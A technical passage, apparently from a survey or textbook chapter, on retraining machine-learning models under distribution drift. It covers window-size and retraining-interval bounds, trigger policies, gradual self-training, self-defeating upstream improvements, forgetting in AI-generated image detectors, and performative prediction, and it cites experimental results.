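$$E(r) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{r}} + rD$$

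The first term is the sampling error, where $c$ grows with the complexity of the model class. The second is the drift error, since the oldest sample is about $r$ steps old. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window and its error:

$$r^\star = \left(\frac{c}{2D}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad E(r^\star) \approx 1.89\,(c^2 D)^{1/3}$$

For $c = 1$ and $D = 0.001$, the best window is about 63 samples. The sampling error is then 0.126 and the drift error 0.063, for a total of about 0.19. With 1,000 samples the sampling error would fall to 0.03, but the drift error could reach 1.

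Because the error grows as the cube root of $D$, halving the error requires the drift to be eight times slower. The error is also larger for more complex models. For classifiers, $c^2$ is proportional to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension were 100 times larger, the best window would be about 290 samples and the error would be 0.88, which is almost no guarantee.

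The formula somewhat overestimates the error because it treats every sample as if it were as old as the oldest. The average sample is half as old, so under steady drift a drift term of $rD/2$ is enough. The best window is then 100 samples and the error is 0.15, but the error still grows with the cube root of $D$. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They also describe a much easier case, in which a small share $\Delta$ of the probability is rearranged at every step and the rest never moves. Any two distributions then differ by at most $\Delta$, however far apart in time, so old samples remain useful and the error can fall to the order of $\Delta$.

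### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

In practice nobody knows $D$, and the algorithm in Mazzetto and Upfal's *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) avoids estimating it. It starts with the latest sample and tests whether to double the window from $r$ to $2r$ samples. It compares each model's average loss on the two windows and finds the largest difference across the model class. If this difference is at most four times the allowance for sampling error, the algorithm doubles the window and tests again. Otherwise it stops and keeps the last $r$ samples.

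This works because doubling the window reduces the sampling error, while increasing the drift error by at most the true difference between the two windows. The algorithm can estimate this difference from many samples, whereas it has only one sample from the current distribution. A large difference also means that the distribution drifted substantially within the last $2r$ samples, so a longer window would have a large drift error too.

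The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best possible value of the bound, apart from a very small logarithmic term. The constant is large because the proof multiplies the sampling allowance by 21, so the theorem describes how the error grows but not its actual size. For classifiers with two labels, the algorithm finds the largest difference by flipping the labels of the newer half of the data and looking for the classifier with the fewest errors on the whole set. Finding that classifier exactly is computationally hard for many model classes. For estimating a discrete distribution, *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces the worst-case sampling allowance with one computed from the data.

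The same trade-off applies to much smaller adjustments. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) compares windows to estimate the current risk of a fixed model, and under steady drift the error of that estimate also grows as $D^{1/3}$. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) finds the same rate for a learner that recomputes only a threshold.

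Generators often change abruptly when a provider releases a new version. If the new version is very different, the training window should go back only to the release. If the change is small, the old data may still be worth using. Suppose there are 100 samples from the new version and 10,000 from the old one, the TV distance between the versions is 0.02, and $c = 1$. Training on the new samples alone gives an error of 0.1. Training on both sets gives a sampling error of about 0.01 and a drift error of about 0.02, for a total of about 0.03.

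### The interval between retrains

The window determines which data to use, but not when to retrain. Suppose the learner's excess loss is zero just after a retrain and then grows at a constant rate $b$, and each retrain costs $C$. Retraining every $\tau$ days has an average daily cost of

$$K(\tau) = \frac{C}{\tau} + \frac{b\tau}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad \tau^\star = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{b}}$$

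Suppose a checker judges 10,000 replies a day, its error rate rises by 0.001 per day, and each extra mistake costs 10 cents. The daily loss then grows by \$1 each day. If a retrain costs \$200, the best interval is 20 days and the average cost is \$20 a day, half for retraining and half for the extra mistakes. Retraining every 10 or every 40 days would cost \$25 a day, so a rough estimate of $b$ is good enough.

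A delay between collecting the data and deploying the new model adds the same amount of staleness at any retraining interval. This raises the model's risk but doesn't change the best interval, as long as the delay doesn't prevent the next retrain from starting on time.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, used a similar cost, the sum of the error rates at every step plus a charge $\alpha$ for each retrain. Their method, UPF, uses a few past results to forecast the error rates of current and future models. It retrains when the 95th percentile of the predicted total cost is lower with retraining than without. They compared UPF with ADWIN, a statistical test for drift, and with CARA, from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), which weighs the retraining cost against the estimated cost of keeping an old model. The oracle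 in the table has access to all future error rates. The task was to predict whether electricity prices would rise or fall.

| Method | Retrains at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Total cost | Retrains at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA (cumulative version) | 0.33 | 2.68 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN (50% significance level) | 1.17 | 2.39 | 1.17 | 3.32 |

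By the square-root rule, a ninefold increase in the retraining cost should triple the interval and reduce the oracle's retrains to about two, but the oracle made none. One reason is that the rule assumes the system runs indefinitely, while the costs and accuracies imply that these runs lasted only eight steps. The average error rate was 34% without retraining and 17% with 5.6 retrains. If that gap grew linearly, its growth rate $b$ was about 0.04 per step, and a single retrain halfway through would have reduced the total error by about 0.7, less than the retraining cost of 0.9.

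The rule also fails at the lower price, where the same $b$ predicts about three retrains but the oracle made 5.6. This may be because accuracy fell fastest soon after training, or because the oracle exploited chance differences between models. Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule has at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrains in $T$ steps, where $L$ is the largest difference in error rate between models trained on consecutive datasets. Even with $L$ as low as 0.04, this allows three retrains at the higher price, so the limit is correct but loose.

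Across a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's was 0.5% lower on flight delays. UPF's lead over the next best method ranged from about 0.1% on restaurant reviews to 18% on wildlife photographs. The small differences in the table mean little, since CARA and the oracle have different costs at $\alpha = 0.9$, where neither retrained and their costs on the same runs should have been equal.

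### Schedules and triggers

Many engineers retrain when an alarm goes off instead of at fixed intervals. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs. One policy retrained at fixed intervals, one when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one when ADWIN detected a change in the error rate. Each could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, depending on the run, and the old model stayed in use until the new one was ready. The learner was a linear classifier, and true labels arrived immediately. The table gives percent accuracy after the drift began for a learner that stayed fixed between retrains.

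| Data | Periodic | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, abrupt drift | 70.3 | 61.8 | 61.4 | 48.9 |
| Synthetic, gradual drift | 71.2 | 61.4 | 55.2 | 50.1 |
| Synthetic, recurring drift | 56.0 | 60.1 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Network intrusions, all types | 84.4 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 28.7 |
| Loan defaults, all types | 70.4 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 48.9 |

On the synthetic data, the periodic policy did better by about 9 to 16 points under abrupt and gradual drift, and these differences were statistically significant. Under recurring drift, where the relation between inputs and labels kept switching back and forth, the error threshold did better by 4 points, but this could be chance ($p = 0.14$).

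The triggers did worse mainly because they used their retrains badly. With a short delay, the error threshold reacted to random fluctuations and used all its allowed retrains before the drift began. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its allowance because the errors never rose sharply enough to trigger the rest.

When a retrain took 520 steps and the schedule called for one every 500, every other retrain was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 allowed retrains took place. Even so, going from a short delay to a long one lowered the periodic policy's accuracy by less than a point under abrupt and gradual drift. Under abrupt drift, the error-threshold policy's accuracy rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, because the delay stopped it from using up its retrains early.

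The set-up favoured periodic retraining. The drift always began halfway through, so about half of the retrains came after it. The error threshold was 27%, but even the periodically retrained learners had an average error rate of about 30% after abrupt drift. A threshold better suited to this learner might have worked much better.

None of these retraining policies was needed when the learner also updated its parameters slightly after every sample. Its accuracy on the synthetic data was then about 77% under every policy, including never retraining, which was better than any result for the fixed learner. This may not hold for deep networks or when labels arrive late.

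Other experiments favour triggers. In *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions* (2023), which used IT operations data, drift-triggered retraining was among the most efficient strategies. On one dataset, three drift detectors retrained a neural network only 4, 7 and 10 times. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) trained a policy to decide when to update a predictor of flight delays. The policy made about 9 updates, compared with 58 on a fixed schedule, and raised the F1 score from 0.17 to 0.21. This is weak evidence for the policy, because the predictor was close to chance under both approaches. About 17.5% of the flights were delayed, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of about 0.30.

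A trigger can also take the budget into account. In *RCCDA*, Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025) keep a running total that rises by the resources each update uses and falls by a fixed allowance at every step. The learner updates only if the expected benefit, estimated from past losses, exceeds a threshold that rises with this total. This makes it harder to use up the budget on early noise, the failure that Dasari observed. They report higher accuracy than four other policies on four datasets.

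*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes the simpler rule of retraining when the probability that the distribution has shifted exceeds the cost of retraining divided by the cost of keeping an outdated model. If these costs are \$200 and \$1,000, a probability above 20% justifies retraining. This probability rises as soon as a provider announces a new version of a generator, before any errors accumulate.

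### Retraining without labels

Fresh labels are often the most expensive part of a retrain. An alarm that uses only the inputs needs none, but it can miss harmful changes. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested such an alarm. On synthetic data, it triggered 15% as many retrains as a daily schedule and came within 0.003 of that schedule's log loss. On heart recordings, it did much worse than daily retraining. The paper attributes this to changes in what each diagnosis looks like, which barely affected the overall distribution of inputs.

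*Gradual self-training* retrains the learner without new labels. The first learner trains on labelled data. At each later step, the current learner assigns labels to the new inputs, and the next learner trains on these *pseudolabels*. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) proves a bound on the method's error for linear classifiers whose scores have Lipschitz constant at most $R$. The proof assumes that each point keeps its label and moves by at most $\rho < 1/R$ per step, and that class frequencies stay the same.

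The proof uses the ramp loss, which here falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0 at a margin of 1. A move of $\rho$ changes the score by at most $\rho R$. If the old learner mislabels a point after the move, the point's margin was at most $\rho R$ before it, so its ramp loss was at least $1 - \rho R$. The share of wrong pseudolabels is therefore at most the old ramp risk divided by $1 - \rho R$. These wrong labels can do harm twice, by misleading the choice of the new learner and by making its risk look too low. With unlimited unlabelled data,

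$$\text{new ramp risk} \le \frac{2}{1 - \rho R} \times \text{old ramp risk} + \alpha^\star$$

where $\alpha^\star$ is the lowest ramp risk that any model in the class can achieve on the new data. Over $T$ steps, an initial ramp risk of $\alpha_0 \ge \alpha^\star$ can grow to at most $\beta^{T+1}\alpha_0$, with $\beta = 2/(1 - \rho R)$. For $\rho R = 0.2$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.01$, this limit is 39% after three steps and 98% after four. Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which the risk grows exponentially until it reaches one half, so without further assumptions, exponential growth is unavoidable for this method.

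Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound that grows only linearly with the number of steps:

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_0 + O\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}\right) + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the first and last risks, $\Delta$ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring distributions, and $n$ is the number of unlabelled inputs per step. $\tilde{O}$ is $O$ with logarithmic factors omitted.

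The two results are compatible. Kumar and colleagues convert each pseudolabel to one class or the other, while Wang and colleagues, in their analysis, use the old learner's raw outputs as labels. The old learner fits its own outputs perfectly, so training on them need not change it. A learner that never changes also satisfies the linear bound, because the Wasserstein bound limits its risk drift to a constant times $\Delta$ per step. The linear bound therefore can't explain why gradual self-training often does better than leaving the learner unchanged.

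It often does much better in experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits rotated by 0 to 5 degrees and tested it on those rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. They also used yearbook portraits, starting with the oldest. The table shows percent accuracy on the final distribution.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the final distribution only | 33.0 | 76.9 |
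| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9 | 83.8 |

They then kept the first and last distributions of digits but changed the steps between them. At each step, they replaced another 5% of the nearly upright digits with digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, rather than rotating all the digits a little further. The TV between neighbouring steps was now at most 0.05, yet gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, against 33.0% for direct adaptation. No step included digits at intermediate angles, so the learner had to label strongly rotated digits without having learned to classify them. A provider that moves its users to a new generator a few percent at a time creates this kind of change.

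The theory of Kumar and colleagues uses the Wasserstein-infinity distance, which is the longest move needed to turn one distribution into another when that longest move is kept as short as possible. This distance was large in the mixing experiment because some images had to turn by about 55 degrees in one step. W1, which is based on the average move, would not have revealed the problem. Each step replaced a twentieth of the images, so its W1 was exactly a twentieth of the W1 between the first and last distributions. The sequence was therefore as short as possible when measured by W1, yet self-training failed on it.

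Adding too many steps can increase the final error, even when the data change smoothly. On four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the error first fell and then rose as they added steps. Their bound doesn't show where this turning point is, because when its constants and logarithms are ignored, its minimum is at less than one step.

The training method matters as well. In a separate set of runs on rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with regularization, which limits how closely a learner can fit its training data, but only 45.8% without it. An unregularized learner can reduce its loss on its own pseudolabels by making its scores larger, without changing any prediction. Even with 20,000 images per step, accuracy was only 55.1% without regularization, compared with 87.4% with it. Using probabilities as pseudolabels instead of definite classes also cut accuracy,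 from 83.8% to 44.1%.

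## Why can a retrained learner still get worse?

Wrong pseudolabels can mislead a learner, but retraining can also fail when every label is correct. Sometimes a new generator has a lower test loss but gives the learner less useful data, so the learner's test loss rises even after retraining. Wu and colleagues call this a *self-defeating improvement*. Retraining can also cause forgetting: a learner fitted to the newest generator gets worse on data from older generators that are still in use.

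### Three sources of error

Let $R^\star$ be the lowest risk that any model could achieve from the original input, $R^\star_g$ the lowest that any learner could achieve from the data that generator $g$ provides, and $R^\star_{g,H}$ the lowest for learners in a class $H$, such as linear classifiers. The excess risk of a learner $f$ in this class then splits into three parts:

$$R(f) - R^\star = \underbrace{R^\star_g - R^\star}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{R^\star_{g,H} - R^\star_g}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(f) - R^\star_{g,H}}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

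A self-defeating improvement has to increase at least one of them.

The *upstream error* grows when the generator discards information the learner needs. Suppose the generator computes features for telling cats from dogs. An update that gives all dogs nearly the same features could make that easier, but a downstream model could no longer use the features to tell one breed from another, even after retraining.

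The *downstream approximation error* grows when the generator's output still contains the needed information but no model in the learner's class can use it. Suppose an object is at position 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the learner must identify the objects at 1 using a single cutoff. The old generator outputs positions 0 and 2 correctly but outputs 1 as 3, so a cutoff at 2.5 works perfectly. A new generator that outputs every position correctly puts the objects at 1 between the other two groups, so any single cutoff is wrong at least a third of the time.

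The *downstream estimation error* grows when the class contains a good learner but training doesn't find it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on six labelled examples. After the generator improves, the best decision boundary has a more complicated shape, and six examples are too few to locate it.

With two generators, $g$ and $h$, the upstream error has two parts of its own:

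$$R^\star_{g,h} - R^\star = \underbrace{R^\star_{g,h} - \min_{h'} R^\star_{g,h'}}_{\text{upstream compatibility error}} + \underbrace{\min_{h'} R^\star_{g,h'} - R^\star}_{\text{excess upstream error}}$$

The *compatibility error* is the cost of pairing $g$ with $h$ instead of with its best possible partner. For example, suppose $x$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and both generators predict whether $x$ is at least 2. Generator $h$ is always right, while $g$ wrongly outputs "yes" when $x$ is 1. A learner can detect $x = 1$ perfectly from the two outputs, because they differ only then. If engineers correct $g$, its error rate falls from 25% to 0, but the two outputs become identical. The learner can then do no better than always answering "no", which is wrong 25% of the time.

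### Detecting cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes photographed by two side-by-side cameras. The generator estimates *disparity*, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right photographs. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so these estimates determine a three-dimensional cloud of points. Two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, use the cloud and the photographs to find cars and pedestrians.

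The team trained the old generator to minimise average depth error and the new one to minimise average disparity error. They judged both by disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The table gives the detectors' average precision after training on each generator's output. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough, either in three dimensions or seen from above.

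| Task and detector | 3D: old | 3D: new | From above: old | From above: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 50.3 | 49.3 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 50.5 | 48.3 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained up to 20 m | 30.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained up to 20 m | 44.1 | 46.1 | 51.8 | 54.0 |

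In the first four rows, seven of the eight scores fell. The drops for cars are only about one point and could be due to chance, since each combination has only one score. Point-RCNN's drop of about seven points for pedestrians is harder to explain that way.

The retrained detector probably got worse on cars because the new generator is less accurate than the old one at longer distances, and most cars are relatively far away. The new generator lowered the disparity error within 20 metres from 1.32 to 1.21, but raised it from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. A disparity error of $\delta$ changes the depth $z$ by roughly $\delta z^2/C$, where $C$ is a constant of the cameras, so the same disparity error causes four times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 20. With perfect disparities, Point-RCNN's 3D score for cars was 68.1, so better depth estimates at the distances where most cars are would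 help a great deal.

Strictly, the loss for cars belongs to the two downstream terms, although Wu and colleagues attribute it to upstream error. The detectors also received the photographs, and an ideal detector could have computed the depths from them, so the upstream error is zero by definition.

The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new generator was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected that the noisier point clouds of distant pedestrians in the training data made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed those pedestrians and retrained the detectors, the new generator gave better results than the old one on all four scores. However, Point-RCNN only regained the scores it had achieved with the old generator and all the training data, while Frustum PointNet finished about three points above its own earlier scores.

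Training the generator and the learner together could prevent some of these failures, but this is often impossible when another company owns the generator or thousands of models depend on it. Similar conflicts can arise over goals other than accuracy. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes an upstream model trained to meet a fairness criterion. Developers who fine-tuned it could undo that choice only by doing worse on other goals.

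### Forgetting older generators

Detectors of AI-generated images have to recognise pictures from old generators as well as new ones, because the old pictures stay in circulation. In *LiteUpdate*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained the NPR detector on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and then fine-tuned it for DALL-E 3. Its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 81.4% on DALL-E 3 but fell from 91.4% to 71.2% on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

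Whether this update is worthwhile depends on the mix of images the detector will process. The update raises accuracy by 23.8 points on the new test and lowers it by 20.1 on the old one, so overall accuracy improves only if the new kind of data makes up more than 20.1/(20.1 + 23.8), or about 46%, of the images. For FreqNet, another detector, fine-tuning for the generator FLUX gained 4.2 points and lost 16.6, so the new share would have to exceed about 80%.

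For a sequence of $T$ generators, let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on generator $j$ after training on generator $i$. The usual measures are average accuracy (AA) and average forgetting (AF):

$$\mathrm{AA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad \mathrm{AF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{j,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

Some papers reverse the sign of AF, and others subtract the final accuracy from the best earlier one instead of from $a_{j,j}$.

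Forgetting occurs because fine-tuning on new images reduces the loss on those images and ignores the loss on old ones. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, approximate the damage. If the parameters $\theta_0$ minimise the old loss $L_0$, its gradient is zero there, and moving to $\theta_1$ raises it by about

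$$L_0(\theta_1) - L_0(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - \theta_0)^\top \nabla^2 L_0(\theta_0)\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Forgetting is therefore small if the parameters move only a little, or move in directions where the old loss is nearly flat. Averaging the old and new parameters is a simple way to limit the movement. Lu and colleagues did this with AIDE, giving a total weight of 0.4 to two fine-tuned versions and 0.6 to the original. Accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 78.9% to 89.7%, while accuracy on version 2.1 fell only from 98.3% to 96.9%. With no weight on the original, both accuracies were lower, at 88.8% on version 3.5 and 89.6% on version 2.1.

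*Replay* addresses the cause directly by mixing stored old examples into the new training data. Wang and colleagues compared it with plain fine-tuning on a sequence of 14 generators. Their method combines parameter averaging, a penalty on harmful movements and 500 stored images. *EvoKnow* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later used the same sequence. It freezes the existing detector, adds a small module for each new generator and trains a router to choose a module for each image. The table gives average accuracy in percent over all generators seen so far.

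| Method | After generator 11 (VQDM) | After 12 (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | After 14 (Stable Diffusion 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.3 | 51.9 | 73.9 |
| Replay of 10% of old data | 83.7 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 96.2 | 87.4 | 92.3 |
| EvoKnow | 96.1 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Retraining on all data | 98.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

Retraining on everything gave 96.0%, so one detector can handle all 14 generators. Most of the loss from plain fine-tuning therefore comes from learning them one at a time. EvoKnow came close to 96.0% with only ten generated images from each new generator and without storing any old ones. Its lead over the other methods is partly due to a different pretrained network, but Peng and colleagues report that it also beat Wang and colleagues' method when both used the same network.

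Plain fine-tuning performed near chance after the twelfth generator and then recovered by 22 points. The file format may explain part of this, because the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the thirteenth generator were JPEGs and those from the other twelve were PNGs. The detector may have been adapting to compression as well as to new generators.

Wang and colleagues also report forgetting, but their figures are inconsistent with their definition of it. They give 12.1 points for replay, which would imply an average accuracy of 101.9% just after the learner had learned each generator.

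*Time to Fake It* (Das, Böse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order among methods on 11 sets of fake faces. Averaged over five training runs, plain fine-tuning fell to 46.6% after the fifth set, two replay methods ended at about 88%, and training on all the accumulated data stayed near 99%.

How much a retrained model forgets varies widely. In *Continual Few-shot Adaptation for Synthetic Fingerprint Detection* (2026), performance on earlier styles of fake fingerprint fell almost to zero without replay. In *Fleet* (2026), a detector's accuracy on the original validation set fell only from 99.98% to 99.78% after five small updates. Its accuracy on GPT-4o images rose from 88.1% to 91.0% during later updates for other generators.

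### Replay and the decision boundary

In *DECODE*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) measured new learning and forgetting separately on eight very different generators. "New accuracy" is the average accuracy on each generator just after training on it.

| Method | Old images stored? | New accuracy | Final average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, plain fine-tuning | No | 95.1 | 68.8 | 30.3 |
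| Effort, plain fine-tuning | No | 99.7 | 98.7 | 1.2 |
| SUR-LID | Yes | 96.7 | 61.2 | 40.6 |
| DFIL | Yes | 97.2 | 88.1 | 10.3 |
| DECODE | Yes | 99.7 | 99.4 | 0.4 |

A team that tested NPR only on the latest generator would have seen about 95% accuracy each time and missed the drop in accuracy on earlier generators. The choice of detector mattered more here than whether it stored old images. Effort hardly forgot anything without storing them, while SUR-LID, which did store them, forgot more than any other method in the table.

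Some apparent forgetting is only a misplaced decision boundary. Cai and colleagues found that a detector's accuracy on an old generator sometimes fell while its AUC stayed high, which suggests that a new threshold could help, as it could have for some fixed detectors. They stored 50 real and 50 generated images from each generator and used them to refit only the detector's last layer. For a detector without their other changes, the refit raised average accuracy after the fourth generator from 69.5% to 96.4%. Without the refit, the same detector recovered to 96.9% by the eighth generator, so looking only at the final score can miss a long period of poor performance.

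Replaying more old data during retraining doesn't always help. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) updated the RINE detector with recent images and varied the share of old data mixed in. The table shows the detector's percent accuracy.

| Version | 19 recent generators | GPT-4o images (Echo-4o) | Chameleon | Average of nine test sets |
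|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 71.7 | 48.8 | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| No replay | 87.3 | 90.1 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| 3% replay | 91.6 | 82.1 | 73.2 | 80.9 |
| 5% replay | 92.1 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 80.5 |
| 10% replay | 91.1 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 79.1 |

Using 5% replay recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on Chameleon but lowered accuracy on the GPT-4o images by 13 points. RINE had not trained on Chameleon, so the loss there reflects weaker generalisation rather than forgetting in the strict sense. Increasing replay from 5% to 10% lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points but slightly raised average AUC, which again suggests that the fixed threshold caused the drop in accuracy.

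Averages can also hide losses for particular groups of people. SOYO, which keeps separate parameters for each generator, had the best final accuracy (93%) of the continual methods that Das and colleagues tested. But on the first generator's images, it scored 0.55 for unequal accuracy across skin tones, where 0 means equal accuracy. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.41, and a detector trained on that generator alone scored 0.07. SOYO matched images of people with darker skin to the right generator's parameters less often than images of people with lighter skin, even though the darker-skinned group had more training images, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the inequality.

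### Three tests before a release

Before releasing a new generator, a team can run three tests and compare each result with $R_0(f_0)$, the old learner's risk on the old generator's outputs.

1. **The old learner on new outputs, $R_1(f_0)$.** This is the risk that users face until the retrained learner is ready. If it is too high, as it was for most of the original detectors on AIGI-26, the generator and the retrained learner should go out together.
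2. **The retrained learner on new outputs, $R_1(f_1)$.** If this is higher than $R_0(f_0)$, the update is self-defeating for this learner, even if retraining helped. The team can then try more labelled examples, which reduce estimation error, or a larger model class, which reduces approximation error. If neither helps, the new outputs may lack something the learner needs.
3. **The retrained learner on old outputs, $R_0(f_1)$.** This measures forgetting, and it matters for as long as the learner still receives old outputs. The test needs a stored sample from each old generator, with results broken down by generator and by any group of users that an average could hide.

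## Does repeated retraining settle when the learner's own predictions change the data?

The three tests before a release assume that the new data will be the same whichever learner the team deploys. This assumption fails when people act on the learner's predictions. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts a clear road may fill it with cars. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative and study what happens when a team keeps retraining on the data that its previous model brought about.

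### Stable models and optimal models

The *distribution map* $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of inputs and true answers that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. The generator here is a population that reacts to the model, such as a bank's borrowers. The distribution depends only on $\theta$, not on earlier deployments, so deploying the same model again produces the same distribution.

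We now have to distinguish the model in use from the model under evaluation. Write $R_\theta(\varphi)$ for the risk of model $\varphi$ on the data that follow from deploying $\theta$. The *performative risk* of a model is $R_\theta(\theta)$, its risk on the data it brings about itself. A *performatively optimal* model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model $\theta_{PS}$ meets a different condition, which is that no other model does better on the data that follow from deploying $\theta_{PS}$:

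$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_\theta R_\theta(\theta), \qquad \theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\varphi R_{\theta_{PS}}(\varphi)$$

*Repeated risk minimization* is retraining in its purest form. The team deploys $\theta_t$, waits for the new data, and fits the best model to them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_\varphi R_{\theta_t}(\varphi)$$

A stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged.

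Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data react. The map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if

$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon \|\theta - \theta'\|$$

for every pair of models. Combining this with the Wasserstein bound limits the risk drift of a fixed model $\varphi$ when the team replaces the deployed model $\theta$ with $\theta'$. If the loss of $\varphi$ has Lipschitz constant $L_z$ in the data, then

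$$|R_{\theta'}(\varphi) - R_\theta(\varphi)| \le L_z\, W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le L_z\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$$

For example, this limits how much the risk of a bank's backup model can change when the bank replaces the model that sets its interest rates.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is $\frac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model predicts a chance of $\frac12 + \theta X$ and is scored by squared error. The term $\varepsilon\theta X$ makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling.

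The best prediction for any fixed set of data is the true chance of heads, so retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$. The table shows this process starting from $\theta = 0$, with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Deployed $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads, $X = 1$ | True chance after deployment | Risk on the data used for fitting | Risk after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
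| 0 (start) | 0.500 | 0.700 | | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.720 | 0.2100 | 0.2020 |
| 0.22 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.2016 | 0.2007 |
| 0.222 | 0.722 | 0.7222 | 0.2007 | 0.2006 |
| 0.2222 (stable) | 0.7222 | 0.7222 | 0.2006 | 0.2006 |
| 0.25 (optimal) | 0.750 | 0.725 | | 0.2000 |

Each retraining cuts the distance to the stable value, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) \approx 0.2222$, by a factor of ten. The performative risk is $\frac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$.

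The stable model predicts the true chance exactly, so no other model could do better if the data stayed the same. But increasing $\theta$ slightly also makes the coin more biased, which makes it easier to predict. The optimal model therefore predicts too high a chance of heads, 75% for a coin that lands heads 72.5% of the time.

Retraining would undo this advantage. If a team started with the optimal model, the next retraining would lower $\theta$ to 0.225. On the existing data, the risk would fall from 0.2000 to 0.1994, so the new model would do better in any test before deployment. After deployment, its risk would rise to 0.2005.

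These differences are tiny because the feedback is weak. Suppose instead that $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.7$, and that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5 so that every prediction is a valid probability. Retraining still settles, now at $\theta \approx 0.333$ with a risk of 0.139, but the optimal model has $\theta = 0.5$ and a risk of 0.05. The optimal model predicts heads with certainty when $X = 1$, and the coin then lands heads 95% of the time.

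A lower performative risk is not always desirable, though. A bank could make its predictions more accurate by charging doubtful borrowers so much that nearly all of them default.

### When retraining converges

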